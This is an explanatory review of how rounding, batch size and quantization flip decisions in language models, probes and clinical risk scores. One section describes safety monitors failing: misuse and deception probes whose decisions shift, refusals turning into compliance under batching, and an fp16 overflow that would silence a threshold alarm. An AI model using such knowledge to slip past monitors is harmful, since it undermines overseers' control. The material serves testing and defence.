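| pplx-decider 1.2 | 50 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| DReX-Max | 50 | 100% | 62% | 0.7 points | 8.9 points |
| Mercury-Decide | 50 | 100% | 28% | 1.0 points | 6.3 points |
| d1-ultra | 47 | 96% | 0% | 3.9 points | 11.1 points |

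The changes in probability are in percentage points. Four services returned the same choice both times for every request, but only pplx-decider also returned identical probabilities. Three calls to d1-ultra failed, and its choice changed in 2 of the remaining 47 pairs.

The test used too few requests to estimate flip rates precisely. For a service with no flips in 50 pairs, the true rate could still be about 6%. For d1-ultra, a 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.5% to 15%. The test also cannot separate rounding from other causes, such as a provider running slightly different versions of a model on different servers. It measured live commercial services, but the requests came from a public benchmark. None of the four studies reports flip rates for a fixed model on real customer traffic.

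### Why the rates differ

The number format explains much of the variation. Changing the server software flipped 6 to 16 of 2,400 decisions by the Clef models running in bf16. The outputs of the smaller fp32 classifiers that Kasa and colleagues tested shifted so little that a similar change had almost no chance of flipping a label.

The 4-bit restarts show that a coarse format can leave more scores unchanged and still cause more flips. After the bf16 restart of Clef, the logits changed on 93% of the questions (roughly 2,240), but only 4 of those decisions flipped. After the first restart of the 4-bit version, the logits changed on 13% of the questions (312), and 22 of those decisions flipped. Rounding probably hid many small differences and enlarged the rest, as it did for image classifiers in fp16.

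Margins explain why the same model and format can have very different flip rates on different sets of questions. Laya's flip rate was about nine times as high on the benchmark questions as on the familiar ones, and the share of questions with a logit gap below 1 was about 15 times as high. These ratios need not match exactly, because the formula depends on the density of margins at zero and the lower flip rate is based on only three flips.

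Having more classes does not always increase the flip rate. Laya's new kind of question had 12 options and no flips in bf16, while the benchmark questions had four options and the highest flip rate. In Kasa and colleagues' earlier comparison of two and five classes, the five-class task was also harder because it asked for finer grades of opinion.

The number of decisions in a row also matters. Kasa and colleagues had GPT-2 continue three prompts in bf16, once alone and once in a batch of 32. The paired continuations first differed at the 4th, 9th and 14th tokens, and between 91 and 119 of their 128 tokens were different. In fp32, all three pairs were identical. Flip rates for generated text are therefore not comparable with those for classifiers that make a single decision.

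### Stable labels with changing scores

An operator who monitors only accuracy would miss most of these changes. When Blagojevich and Sunderland moved Clef from transformers to vLLM, 155 of its decisions on a larger set of 31,275 questions flipped. Accuracy changed by about 0.01 percentage points, or three questions, because the flips nearly cancelled out.

Comparing individual labels would reveal the 155 flips, but scores can also move without changing any label. This matters when another part of the system compares the same score with a different threshold. For example, Subramanian tested a system in which a cheap decision model judges every case and passes uncertain ones to a more expensive model. With a cut-off of 80%, a case whose leading option gets 83% on the first call and 76% on the second is passed on only the second time. Jev's probabilities moved by up to 7 points between identical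 requests, so this could happen even though its choices never changed.

Kasa and colleagues found the same problem when classifiers could decline to answer. They set a confidence threshold so that each classifier would answer about 90% of the texts. Converting from fp32 to bf16 changed the decision to answer or decline on 2.1% of texts, about twice the share whose label changed.

Even very small shifts in probability can change a decision. On a Samsung phone that used 8-bit integers with a recomputed scale, replacing the other seven texts in a batch of eight changed the probabilities of all 64 test texts, by at most 0.6 percentage points. No label changed, but one text crossed a separate threshold of the kind an app might use to trigger an action, and four texts moved one place in a ranking.

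## Measured changes after quantization and other compression

Quantization usually disturbs scores much more than a new server program or a different batch size. It also reduces the memory the larger Clef model needs from 54 GB in bf16 to 29 GB at 8 bits or 17 GB at 4 bits. Rounding the weights creates a slightly different model, so its answers can be repeatable and still differ from the original's. Blagojevich and Sunderland therefore treat flips after quantization as a tradeoff for the saved memory, but treat flips between two identical servers as a defect.

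### How rounding the weights moves a score

A common quantization method divides the weights into groups and gives each group its own scale factor. If the largest weight in a group is 0.7, then with 4 bits, the whole numbers run from −7 to 7, so the scale is 0.1, and a weight of 0.34 becomes 3, which stands for 0.3. With 8 bits, the scale is about 0.0055, and the same weight becomes 62, which stands for about 0.342. The largest possible error is half the scale, which is 0.05 at 4 bits and about 0.003 at 8 bits.

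If a score is the sum of 1,000 such weights, each multiplied by 1 or −1, and the rounding errors are independent, 4-bit rounding typically changes the score by about 0.9 and 8-bit rounding by about 0.05. Adding the same products in a different order in fp32 would typically change it by roughly 0.00001.

Blagojevich and Sunderland measured the effect of quantization on the same 2,400 questions they used in their restart tests. They ran each quantized model and its bf16 counterpart on the same server program, so software differences did not add to the flips.

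| What changed | Flips, Clef-flash | Flips, Clef |
|---|---|---|
| Software, batch size or kernel in bf16 (largest effect) | 10 (0.4%) | 16 (0.7%) |
| Restart of a 4-bit server | 20 (0.8%) | 22 (0.9%) |
| From bf16 to 8-bit integers | 21 (0.9%) | 25 (1.0%) |
| From bf16 to 8-bit floating point | 51 (2.1%) | 39 (1.6%) |
| From bf16 to 4-bit integers | 139 (5.8%) | 84 (3.5%) |
| From bf16 to 4-bit floating point | 139 (5.8%) | 136 (5.7%) |

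Using 8-bit floating point flipped more decisions than a restart for both models, contrary to the team's prediction. Conversion to 8-bit integers flipped only slightly more decisions than a restart of the 4-bit server. Conversion to 4 bits flipped several times as many.

### Scale factors, deleted layers and unfamiliar questions

Rounding error depends on the largest weight in a group as well as the number of bits. If one weight in the group above were 7 instead of 0.7, the 4-bit scale would rise to 1, and every weight smaller than 0.5 would become 0. Using smaller groups limits each outlier's effect to fewer weights but requires storing more scale factors.

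Khan and Tiwari tested quantization on Laya, the decision model with 421 million parameters. Rounding its weights to 4 bits changed 76% of decisions on the 1,494 model-written items when each weight matrix had a single scale, 9.6% when each output of a layer had its own scale, and 5.5% when each group of 32 weights did. The next table shows the kinds of question that Laya had seen in training separately from the public benchmarks.

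| Change to Laya | Flips, familiar questions | Flips, public benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 8 bits, one scale per output | 0.5% | 3.4% |
| 6 bits, groups of 32 | 1.3% | 5.9% |
| 4 bits, groups of 32 | 4.3% | 21.4% |
| 4 bits, one scale per output | 8.9% | 36.5% |
| Top 6 of 28 layers deleted | 0.9% | 9.1% |
| Top 8 of 28 layers deleted | 2.5% | 24.2% |

As with the switch to bf16, the benchmark questions flipped far more often because Laya's leading options had similar scores.

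A standard conversion can also change many decisions. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, offers an 8-bit mode that rounds the weights in advance and the intermediate values during the calculation. This mode changed 30% of Laya's decisions on the model-written items, and accuracy fell from 87% to about 67%. When Khan and Tiwari kept one type of layer in fp32, only 2.9% of decisions changed. They suspect that a few very large values enter this layer and inflate the scale, but they did not inspect the values. At least nine 8-bit versions of Laya were already available online. Khan and Tiwari found no accompanying evaluation of changed decisions and did not test those versions.

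### Equal accuracy with different answers

Compression, like a change of machine, can leave accuracy unchanged when as many decisions flip from right to wrong as from wrong to right. Suppose a spam filter and its 4-bit copy sort the same ten messages.

| Messages | Original filter | 4-bit copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Right | Right |
| 6 and 7 | Right | Wrong |
| 8 and 9 | Wrong | Right |
| 10 | Wrong | Wrong |
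| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |

Both filters get seven messages right, but four of the ten decisions flip.

Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, calculate how much two versions of a classifier can disagree when they are equally accurate. If both have accuracy a, the share of cases that both get right can range from 2a − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) to a. At 60% accuracy, both may be right on anywhere from 20% to 60% of cases. Higher accuracy leaves less room for disagreement. Two versions that are both 95% accurate must both be right on at least 90% of cases, so at most 10% of their decisions can differ.

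In real models, fewer answers change than a small accuracy difference would allow, but the number is still large. Blagojevich and Sunderland compared Clef with its 4-bit integer version on their full set of 31,275 questions. The 4-bit version answered six fewer questions correctly, a drop of 0.02 percentage points, but 436 answers went from right to wrong and 430 from wrong to right. The flip rate was 3.2% of all answers, so about 135 more must have changed from one wrong answer to another.

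### Why gains and losses nearly cancel

Counting flips became a common way to judge compressed language models after *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared six quantization schemes on seven tasks. Felicio reports that Xu and colleagues had already used a similar measure for compressed BERT models in 2021.

In most of the comparisons by Dutta and colleagues, accuracy stayed within 1% of the original. But under one 4-bit scheme, 8–16% of answers flipped on MMLU, a difficult multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and 3–6% flipped on PIQA, an easier test about everyday physical situations. Only one of the six schemes caused almost no flips. It rounded the weights to 8 bits but kept intermediate results at 16 bits.

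Dutta and colleagues count only changes between right and wrong answers. Including changes from one wrong answer to another would raise the MMLU figures by about 43%, to roughly 11–23%. Comparisons with the other flip rates in this section need to allow for this.

The balance between gains and losses needs explaining, because on a question with four options any change to a right answer makes it wrong, while only one of the three possible changes to a wrong answer makes it right. Dutta and colleagues attribute the balance to wrong answers changing more easily, because their margins are smaller. For the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on MMLU, the two leading options were on average 76 percentage points apart when the answer was right and 43 when it was wrong. The 4-bit scheme changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones.

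These rates alone do not make the gains and losses in correct answers cancel exactly. If such a model initially gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, it loses 30 right answers and changes 53 wrong ones. If a third of those 53 become correct, it gains about 18, so accuracy falls by only 1.2 points although 83 answers have changed. Full cancellation would require more than half of the 53 to become correct. The actual share is often above a third, because the correct option tends to score close to the top option even when the model ranks it second.

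Laya's benchmark results show the same mechanism. Rounding to 4 bits in groups of 32 changed 171 of its 800 answers, 52 from right to wrong, 48 from wrong to right and 71 from one wrong answer to another. Before rounding, Laya had answered 37% of the questions correctly, so about 18% of its right answers and about 24% of its wrong ones changed. Of the changed wrong answers, 40% became right. Deleting the top eight layers changed 194 answers, including 53 from right to wrong and 57 from wrong to right.

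The balance is also expected of any well-calibrated classifier, because two options with almost equal probabilities are almost equally likely to be correct. Small errors flip only these near-ties, so they correct about as many decisions as they spoil. Large errors also overturn clear leads, where the leading option is usually right, so accuracy falls. Laya's accuracy dropped to 25% when 4-bit rounding with a single scale per matrix changed three quarters of its decisions.

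Flips can matter even when accuracy stays the same. Dutta and colleagues had GPT-4 grade conversations from a benchmark of 80 two-turn tasks, and compressed models with many flips did significantly worse than the originals. This is weak evidence of harm for a user who needs only a single label. Flips matter more directly when someone has already acted on the old answers, or when they improve results for some people and worsen them for others.

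### Total variation as a guide to the flip rate

Reports on compressed models often state how far the probabilities moved but not how many decisions changed. Felicio examined how to convert between the two, using 802 altered copies of 19 language models. The copies were altered in nine ways, including rounding to between 3 and 8 bits, setting some weights to zero, removing layers and adding random noise. At every step, the original and the copy received the same preceding text, so an early difference could not cause later ones.

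The flip rate was close to the average total variation. Their ratio had a median of 1.05 and was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies. When the average total variation is 3 percentage points, about 3% of the model's token choices change.

The proof that a label can flip only when its gap is at most twice the total variation does not imply such a close match. Felicio derives an upper limit on the flip rate from it, and the copies typically reached only 16% of that limit. A simple case explains the ratio better. Suppose only two tokens compete, with a logit gap g, and the leading one has probability p. A small change Δg in the gap moves that probability by about p(1 − p) × |Δg|, which is also the total variation. If all gaps from zero upwards are equally common, with density ρ(0), the average over all gaps is

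average total variation ≈ ρ(0) × E|Δg| / 2,

because the area under the curve p(1 − p) from g = 0 upwards is exactly 1/2. The right-hand side is the flip-rate formula for the two leading classes, so the ratio is 1.

Real text differs from this case in two ways, which largely offset each other in Felicio's data. Large gaps are rarer than small ones, which lowers the total variation and raises the ratio. Tokens outside the top two also gain and lose probability, which adds total variation without necessarily causing flips, and so lowers the ratio.

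### KL divergence and its square root

Compression reports more often give the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the sum of p log(p/q) over all possible tokens, where p is a token's original probability and q is its probability after compression. It is zero if the two distributions are identical.

Suppose a model gives two tokens 60% and 40%, and a compressed copy gives them 58% and 42%. The total variation is 2 percentage points and the KL divergence is about 0.0008. If the copy gives 56% and 44% instead, the total variation doubles to 4 points, but the KL divergence roughly quadruples, to 0.0033.

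For small disturbances, the logit gap and the expected number of flips grow in proportion to the disturbance's size, while KL divergence grows with its square. The flip rate therefore grows with the square root of KL. Felicio checked this on models that their developer had trained to tolerate 4-bit rounding. Their KL divergence was 0.29 to 0.57 times that of ordinary 4-bit versions, but their flip rate was 0.55 to 0.77 times as high. Looking only at KL would overestimate the reduction in flips.

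The square root of the KL divergence also has to be multiplied by a factor that depends on the model and the text. In Felicio's data this factor ranged from 0.13 to 0.565, so a KL divergence of 0.01 could mean that anywhere from 1.3% to 5.7% of decisions flip.

Most of this variation arises because reports average KL over all tokens and readers then take the square root of that average. Suppose every token in one text has a KL of 0.01, while in another text one token in a hundred has a KL of 1 and the rest have 0. The average KL is 0.01 in both texts, but the average of the individual square roots is 0.1 in the first and 0.01 in the second, so the second should have far fewer flips. School mathematics problems resemble the second text, since the model is almost certain of most tokens and a few account for most of the divergence. In encyclopedia text, the uncertainty is more even across tokens.

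This makes KL risky for comparisons between reports. Felicio took pairs of copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10%. When the copies came from the same model and text, KL ranked the wrong one as closer to the original in 0.2% of pairs. Across different models and texts, it did so in 10.8% of pairs, compared with 1.3% for total variation.

### Where the predictions fail

The square-root rule holds up to a KL divergence of about 0.25. In Felicio's rounding tests, most 4-bit models were below this, but some reached 0.75. At 2 bits, 94–100% of decisions flipped and the rule failed completely, but total variation still predicted the flip rate to within 25%.

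Felicio also tested three models outside the main study. For one of them, the flip rate on computer code was only 0.91 times the total variation. With quantized versions that people use, rather than simulated ones, the ratio of flip rate to total variation stayed within the earlier range in 37 of 38 cases.

Khan and Tiwari found larger failures in Laya. With rounded weights, the ratio was 0.92 on familiar questions but 1.83 on the public benchmarks. This fits Felicio's explanation, because many benchmark questions had a gap close to zero. When they deleted layers, the ratio on familiar questions fell to 0.07. Removing Laya's top six layers changed only 0.7% of its decisions on the model-written items, although the total variation averaged 44%.

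Deleting the top layers mainly shrank the logits, which, like temperature scaling, usually leaves the top-ranked option unchanged. Deleting seven layers lowered Laya's average confidence from 92% to 35%, so fewer than half of its answers could have met a threshold of at least 80% confidence for acting on them. After six layers were deleted, temperature scaling largely restored the match between confidence and accuracy.

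The effect of removing layers depends on the model. Removing six layers changed 3.7% of Laya's decisions across all 2,294 items, but 21.4% in a similar classifier built on a different base model.

Neither total variation nor the flip rate measures harm. Felicio compared two ways of setting weights to zero in a model with 4 billion parameters. Both gave the same KL divergence and nearly the same flip rate on mathematics problems, but accuracy fell by 33.3 percentage points with one and rose by 4.8 with the other.

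### Exact ties in bf16

Some flips need almost no disturbance because the two highest logits are exactly equal. In Felicio's bf16 models, the possible logit values were spaced 0.0625 to 0.25 apart. The two highest logits were tied in a median of 1.16% of token predictions, with a range of 0.15% to 6.21% depending on the model and text. At the median rate, a 200-token answer contains about two ties.

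If a slightly altered copy breaks every tie and is equally likely to favour either token, about half of the ties flip. At the median tie rate, this alone would change almost 0.6% of decisions, however small the alteration. Felicio found that ties account for most flips when the disturbance is very small. Computing the final logits in fp32 removes ties caused by the coarse grid, but it cannot restore digits lost in earlier steps.

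### Scores that move beneath unchanged answers

Compression has a similar effect on models that interpret images. In *BEFORE THE FLIP*, Saha, Dipta and colleagues (2026) asked the model LLaVA 9,000 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a picture contains a truck. Accuracy was 86.07% at 8 bits and 85.92% at 4 bits, a difference of 13 questions. Rounding from 16 to 4 bits flipped 265 answers (2.9%).

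The team also measured how much compression changed the gap between the scores for "yes" and "no". For comparison, they ran the 16-bit model with the image information replaced by the same average values for every picture. Suppose the gap is 4 with the real image and −1 with the average values. If compression lowers the gap from 4 to 3.5, it has moved the gap 10% of the way to −1, and the answer is still "yes".

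Across the 8,277 questions for which replacing the image made a measurable difference, the gap moved an average of 0.9% of the way at 8 bits and 7.6% at 4 bits.

The result suggests that 4-bit rounding moved the scores more than 8-bit rounding did, while about 97% of the answers stayed the same. It does not show that the compressed model ignores images. Of the flipped answers, 42.6% matched the answer given without the real image, almost exactly the 42.7% expected by chance. When Saha and colleagues used a plain grey picture as the comparison, the shift was close to zero or went in the opposite direction.

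### Disagreement between two copies as a warning

Flips are concentrated among uncertain answers, so an operator might run two quantized copies of a model and treat disagreement as a sign of error. Khan and T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, tested this on 8,398 multiple-choice questions with two small language models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B. An 8-bit copy answered each question. The warning signal was the total probability assigned by a second, coarser copy to the answers the 8-bit copy did not choose.

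They compared this signal with the entropy of the 8-bit copy's own probabilities, which is high when the probability is spread evenly over the options. They also tried running the 8-bit copy again with the options in a different order. The table shows how often each signal ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect signal would score 1.

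| Warning signal | Extra run | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the 8-bit copy | None | 0.682 | 0.767 |
| Disagreement with a 6-bit copy | One, at 6 bits | 0.684 | 0.766 |
| Disagreement after reordering the options | One, at 8 bits | 0.732 | 0.809 |

Disagreement between the two copies detected errors no better than the model's own confidence. Combining disagreement with confidence raised the smaller model's error-detection score by 0.009, too little to matter much in practice. Disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.83 with entropy, so it mostly repeated information already in the first copy's probabilities.

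Coarser quantization made disagreement between copies a worse signal of error. The 6-bit copy of the smaller model gave a different answer from the 8-bit copy on 15.8% of questions but had almost the same accuracy. At 4 bits, half of the answers differed and accuracy fell from 49.5% to 36.8%. At 3 bits, the copy's answers were close to random. One measure of its disagreement scored 0.410, worse than chance, because a near-random copy disagrees most with confident answers, which are more often right.

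Khan and T also replaced 4-bit rounding with random noise of the same average size. The noisy copies detected errors about as well as the rounded one, so the little information in the signal does not seem to come from quantization itself. Reordering the options worked better, probably because it tests whether the answer depends on something that should be irrelevant, but it still requires a second full run. The entropy signal, which needs no second run, was better than either of these methods for deciding which questions to pass from the smaller model to the larger one when the total amount of weight data read was the same.

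## Refusals, activation monitors and clinical risk scores

Classifiers help decide whether a chatbot answers a dangerous request or whether a doctor treats a patient as high-risk. A flip in these decisions can do much more harm than a flip in sorting film reviews. Few studies have measured flips in decisions of this kind, and most of those studies concern language models.

### Activation probes

When a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers for every token. An activation probe computes a score from one of these lists, for example the likelihood that the user wants help with a cyberattack. Probes need little extra computation because the model produces the lists anyway. Khatri cites probes designed to detect deception and others that already monitor commercial models for misuse. An operator usually trains a probe once, with one number format and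 batch size, and then applies it under whatever conditions the server uses.

Khatri tested 768 probes on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B. Half of the probes classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other half checked text messages for spam. Each probe was applied at one token, either the last token of the prompt or the 5th, 10th or 20th token generated after it. Khatri then ran the models with different batch sizes and number formats and compared the probes' decisions case by case.

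On average, 0.076% of decisions flipped at the prompt (about one in 1,300) and 2.76% at the 20th generated token. The table breaks these averages down by what changed and shows how often the model generated a different token.

| What changed | Different first token | Different 20th token | Flips at the prompt | Flips at the 20th token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size, in fp32 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
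| Batch size, in fp16 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 0.02% | 0.6% |
| Batch size, in bf16 | 2.1% | 25.1% | 0.14% | 3.6% |
| From fp32 to fp16 | 0.4% | 4.7% | 0.01% | 0.7% |
| From fp32 to bf16 | 2.6% | 31.7% | 0.12% | 4.4% |

The first row covers the 201,960 fp32 evaluations without a flip discussed earlier.

About 96% of the flips at the 20th token occurred where the model had written different text in the two runs. Khatri compared the text at four positions. It matched at all four in 79% of cases, and 0.15% of the probes' decisions flipped in those cases. In the other 21% of cases, 12.9% of the decisions flipped.

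At the prompt, before the model had written anything, the probes flipped on 0.11% of the cases whose text later diverged and 0.07% of the others, so the diverging cases did not start much closer to the decision boundary. Once the text had diverged, between 12.5% and 15.8% of decisions flipped, whichever change of format or batch size had caused the divergence. Coarser formats cause more flips mainly because they make the text diverge more often.

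In Khatri's tests, the correct label stays the same when the generated text changes, because the probe judges the original review or message. A misuse monitor may instead judge the model's answer. If only one of two answers contains dangerous instructions, the monitor's decisions should differ, so the 12.9% figure can't be used as an error rate for such monitors.

Most of the flips would not have shown up as a change in accuracy. At the 20th token, 6,671 decisions changed in one direction and 6,813 in the other, and accuracy moved by only 0.31 percentage points on average.

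Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive because they face harder cases with smaller margins. Operators of these probes also usually choose a strict threshold to avoid false alarms. By the flip-rate formula, harder cases raise the flip rate because more scores fall near the threshold, but a strict threshold may lower it if scores are sparse there. The flip rate among all requests could then be low even if a noticeable share of the alarms changes. Khatri's batches of 4 to 16 were small for a commercial server.

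One combination, Gemma in fp16, failed for a different reason. Some of Gemma's internal values exceed 65,504, the largest number fp16 can hold, and all of its output logits became "not a number", a special code for an undefined result. Under the usual floating-point rules, testing whether such a value is at least 0.8 returns false, so a monitor that raises an alarm at 0.8 or higher would never raise one. Khatri excluded these runs from the flip rates.

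### How one token changes the rest of the text

Text usually diverges at a near tie between two tokens. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a model running in bf16. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. Under different serving conditions, "know" had 46.64% and "have" 46.65%. The model wrote a different word, and the two texts diverged from there.

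Longer texts have more chances to diverge. In Khatri's tests, changing the batch size in bf16 made about 26% of texts diverge within 20 tokens. This corresponds to a chance of roughly 1.5% at each token, because 0.985²⁰ is about 0.74. If the rate stayed the same, about 95% of 200-token answers would diverge. The actual rate varies with the text, because at some positions one token has nearly all the probability, while at others several tokens have similar probabilities.

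Yuan and colleagues studied reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. They allowed the models up to 32,768 tokens per question and always chose the most likely next token. They ran each question under 12 conditions, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. For one reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, more than 90% of the answers to a set of mathematics problems diverged in bf16, compared with 2.2% in fp32.

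The next table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 conditions, in percentage points, for the reasoning model and an ordinary model of similar size. The AIME test has 30 problems from a mathematics competition, and MATH500 is a larger collection of problems.

| Model | Test | bf16 | fp16 | fp32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | AIME | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
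| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | MATH500 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (ordinary) | AIME | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (ordinary) | MATH500 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0 |

On a 30-problem test, the figure of 9.15 points amounts to fewer than three problems. On MATH500, the same model's accuracy varied by only about one point, although nearly every response had diverged in bf16. Some changes between right and wrong answers will have cancelled out, but many of the diverging responses probably reached the same final answer. The share of responses that diverge is therefore a poor estimate of the share of decisions that flip.

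Answer lengths varied more. On AIME, the lengths of the reasoning model's answers to the same question had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens in bf16, compared with about 210 for the ordinary model. A monitor that checks a reasoning model's intermediate steps may therefore receive very different text for the same question.

### Refusals

A chatbot's refusal to explain how to build a bomb is also a decision, but no single score determines it. The model writes its reply token by token, and a person or another program has to judge whether the reply is a refusal. A small numerical difference can flip the decision by changing an early token, for instance from "I", which would have begun "I can't help with that", to "Sure".

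*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) combines four experiments on whether batching changes refusals. The first tested three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters at batch sizes from 1 to 32, always selecting the most likely token. The safety questions included harmful requests, attempts to trick the model into answering such requests, and tests for social bias. Ordinary knowledge and reasoning questions were the comparison.

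A program labelled the replies. The labels changed for 0.51% of the safety questions and 0.14% of the ordinary ones, which suggested that batching affects safety behaviour in particular.

Manual review weakened this result considerably. Of 63 suspected flips, only 17 were real changes in behaviour. In many of the others, the model had phrased its refusal differently and the program had mislabelled one version. Kadadekar estimates a corrected rate of about 0.16%, which is close to the original figure for ordinary questions, so much of the apparent difference may have come from the labelling program. A single reviewer made all 63 judgements, so nobody knows how often a second reviewer would have disagreed.

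The second experiment extended the test to 15 models. Safety labels changed 0.94 times as often as labels for ordinary questions, so there was no general tendency for safety decisions to change more often. Flip rates for safety questions ranged from 0% to 2.39% across models, and the type of safety training did not predict which models were unstable. How often a model's text changed at all was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.91 with its safety flip rate. Some correlation is unavoidable, because a label can change only if the text does.

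In this larger test, 159 replies changed from compliance to refusal and 81 from refusal to compliance. A program again assigned the labels, and the first experiment showed how often such a program records a changed decision when only the wording has changed.

The third experiment varied which other requests the server handled at the same time. Kadadekar found no overall effect, but the test could detect only effects of at least 4.7 percentage points, about 30 times the corrected flip rate. Of the 31 flips, 28 went towards the less safe reply, the opposite of the pattern across the 15 models, so it remains unclear whether batching favours either direction. Kadadekar could also confirm only 22.1% of the time that the requests had shared a batch.

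The fourth experiment gives the best evidence about the cause. Kadadekar used the server program vLLM to rerun 55 cases whose labels had changed in the first experiment. With vLLM's usual kernels, 22 labels flipped and 25 texts changed. With batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order for every batch size, no labels or texts changed. The flips on this server therefore depended on the usual kernels, whose rounding varies with the batch.

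Kadadekar chose cases that had already changed once, so these 22 flips do not mean that 40% of refusals are unstable. The other 33 did not flip again, perhaps because the first experiment ran on different hardware and software. A list of unstable requests made on one server may therefore be of limited use on another.

All of these experiments used small models, and none used random sampling. Commercial chatbots often choose tokens partly at random, which can by itself turn a refusal into compliance when a user repeats a request. Rounding adds to this variation. Yuan and colleagues found that the number format and hardware could still affect average accuracy under random sampling, though some of the differences they measured were probably due to chance.

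Kadadekar also reports that quantization had much larger effects than batching in companion studies on the same systems. Kadadekar therefore recommends testing refusals first after quantization, and then with the batch size and kernels that the service will use.

### Dedicated content-safety classifiers

Many online services run a separate classifier to check messages for threats, hate speech and other harmful content. Such a classifier is often called a guard model if it is built around a language model. No published study appears to have counted flips in a dedicated content-safety classifier after a change in number format or batch size. Kasa and colleagues mention content moderation as a use of text classifiers but do not test it.

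The available evidence concerns accuracy, which leaves the flip rate, the share of decisions that change, largely undetermined. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) reports that quantizing its guard model preserved more than 98% of benchmark accuracy and reduced memory use by a factor of 4.2. Suppose the original model classifies messages as "safe" or "unsafe" with 90% accuracy, and the quantized one keeps exactly 98% of that, or 88.2%. At least 1.8% of decisions must have changed, and as many as 21.8% could have if the two models never make a mistake on the same message.

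*Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) includes a small repeat test. The researchers ran their experiments three times and checked the results with an online moderation service. All variances were below 0.001. A variance of 0.001 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.03. If the results are on a scale from 0 to 1, that is about 3 percentage points, enough to move a borderline message across a threshold. The test also did not separate changes in the moderation service from changes in the replies it checked.

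*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) applies thresholds to whole models instead of individual messages. It computes a score from a model's activations to detect whether someone has removed its safety training. A model passes above 3.5 and counts as critical below 2. Converting Llama-3.1-8B from fp16 to 4 bits lowered its score for harmful content from 5.67 to 5.42, the largest relative change in the test, but the model still passed by about 2. A moderation service can't rely on such a wide margin, because some of the messages it receives will score close to the threshold.

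Some systems ask a general language model to write a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe" instead of computing a separate score. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out that people who use one language model to judge another's output usually assume that the same input always produces the same verdict. But when the two verdict tokens are nearly tied, small numerical differences can change the verdict. If the judge writes an explanation first, a different word early on can also change it.

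### Predicting deaths after a heart attack

Medical risk scores often come from models much simpler than language models. A hospital might estimate a patient's risk of dying within 30 days and offer closer monitoring if the risk is above a threshold. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, studied how often such decisions change when the same kind of model is trained again. Retraining produces new weights, so these changes are not evidence about rounding, but their frequency is a useful comparison for changes that rounding causes.

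The team used data from GUSTO-I, a large trial of heart attack treatments in which 7% of patients died within 30 days. They set the decision threshold near 7% too. They trained logistic regression models and neural networks 100 times each, on 500 or 5,000 patients, and applied every model to the same 10,000 other patients. In one version of the experiment, they drew new training patients each time. In the other, they kept the training patients fixed and changed only the random choices made during training, such as the initial weights.

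Miller and Blume measure a patient's flip rate as the share of model pairs that classify the patient differently. If 90 of 100 models place a patient above the threshold and 10 place the patient below it, 900 of the 4,950 pairs differ, so the flip rate is about 18%.

The paper shows the flip rates for the heart attack patients only as curves, but it gives exact figures for simulated patients, where the threshold was about 53%. The table shows the results for a neural network with two hidden layers and patients whose true risk was between 40% and 50%. The middle column gives the range that contains the central 95% of predictions for a patient.

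| Training data | Range of predicted risk | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 500 new patients each time | 49 points | 40% |
| 5,000 new patients each time | 15 points | 16% |
| The same 500 patients | 14 points | 6% |
| The same 5,000 patients | 9 points | 7% |

Two training runs of the neural network on identical data often gave the same patient noticeably different risks. Logistic regression, trained without random choices, always gave the same result on the same data. With 5,000 training patients, every type of model had an accuracy of about 74%, so the neural network's instability brought no visible gain in accuracy.

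Among the real patients, the neural networks' predictions varied most for those at high risk. Their predicted risks were usually far above the 7% threshold, so most of them stayed in the high-risk group after retraining. The patients who changed groups were again mostly those near the threshold. Overall accuracy was about 93%, but predicting that every patient survives would be just as accurate, so accuracy is of very little use for judging individual decisions here.

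If the predictions follow a bell curve, a range of 9 points means that two retrained networks typically differ by about 2.7 points for the same patient. In tests by Kasa and colleagues, changing the batch size in fp32 moved probabilities by less than 0.001 points. If the density of patients near the threshold is the same in both cases, the flip-rate formula predicts thousands of times fewer flips from rounding of that size than from retraining. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different models, and it doesn't apply to large models in bf16 or 4-bit formats, whose scores can move by several points.

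A hospital knows when it installs a retrained model and can compare the old and new decisions beforehand. But the batch size, which can affect rounding, can change between two requests without anyone noticing.

### The person affected

Suppose a bank approves loan applications that score at least 0.8. An application that would have scored 0.8001 if processed alone scores 0.7999 in a large batch, so the bank rejects it because other people applied at the same time.

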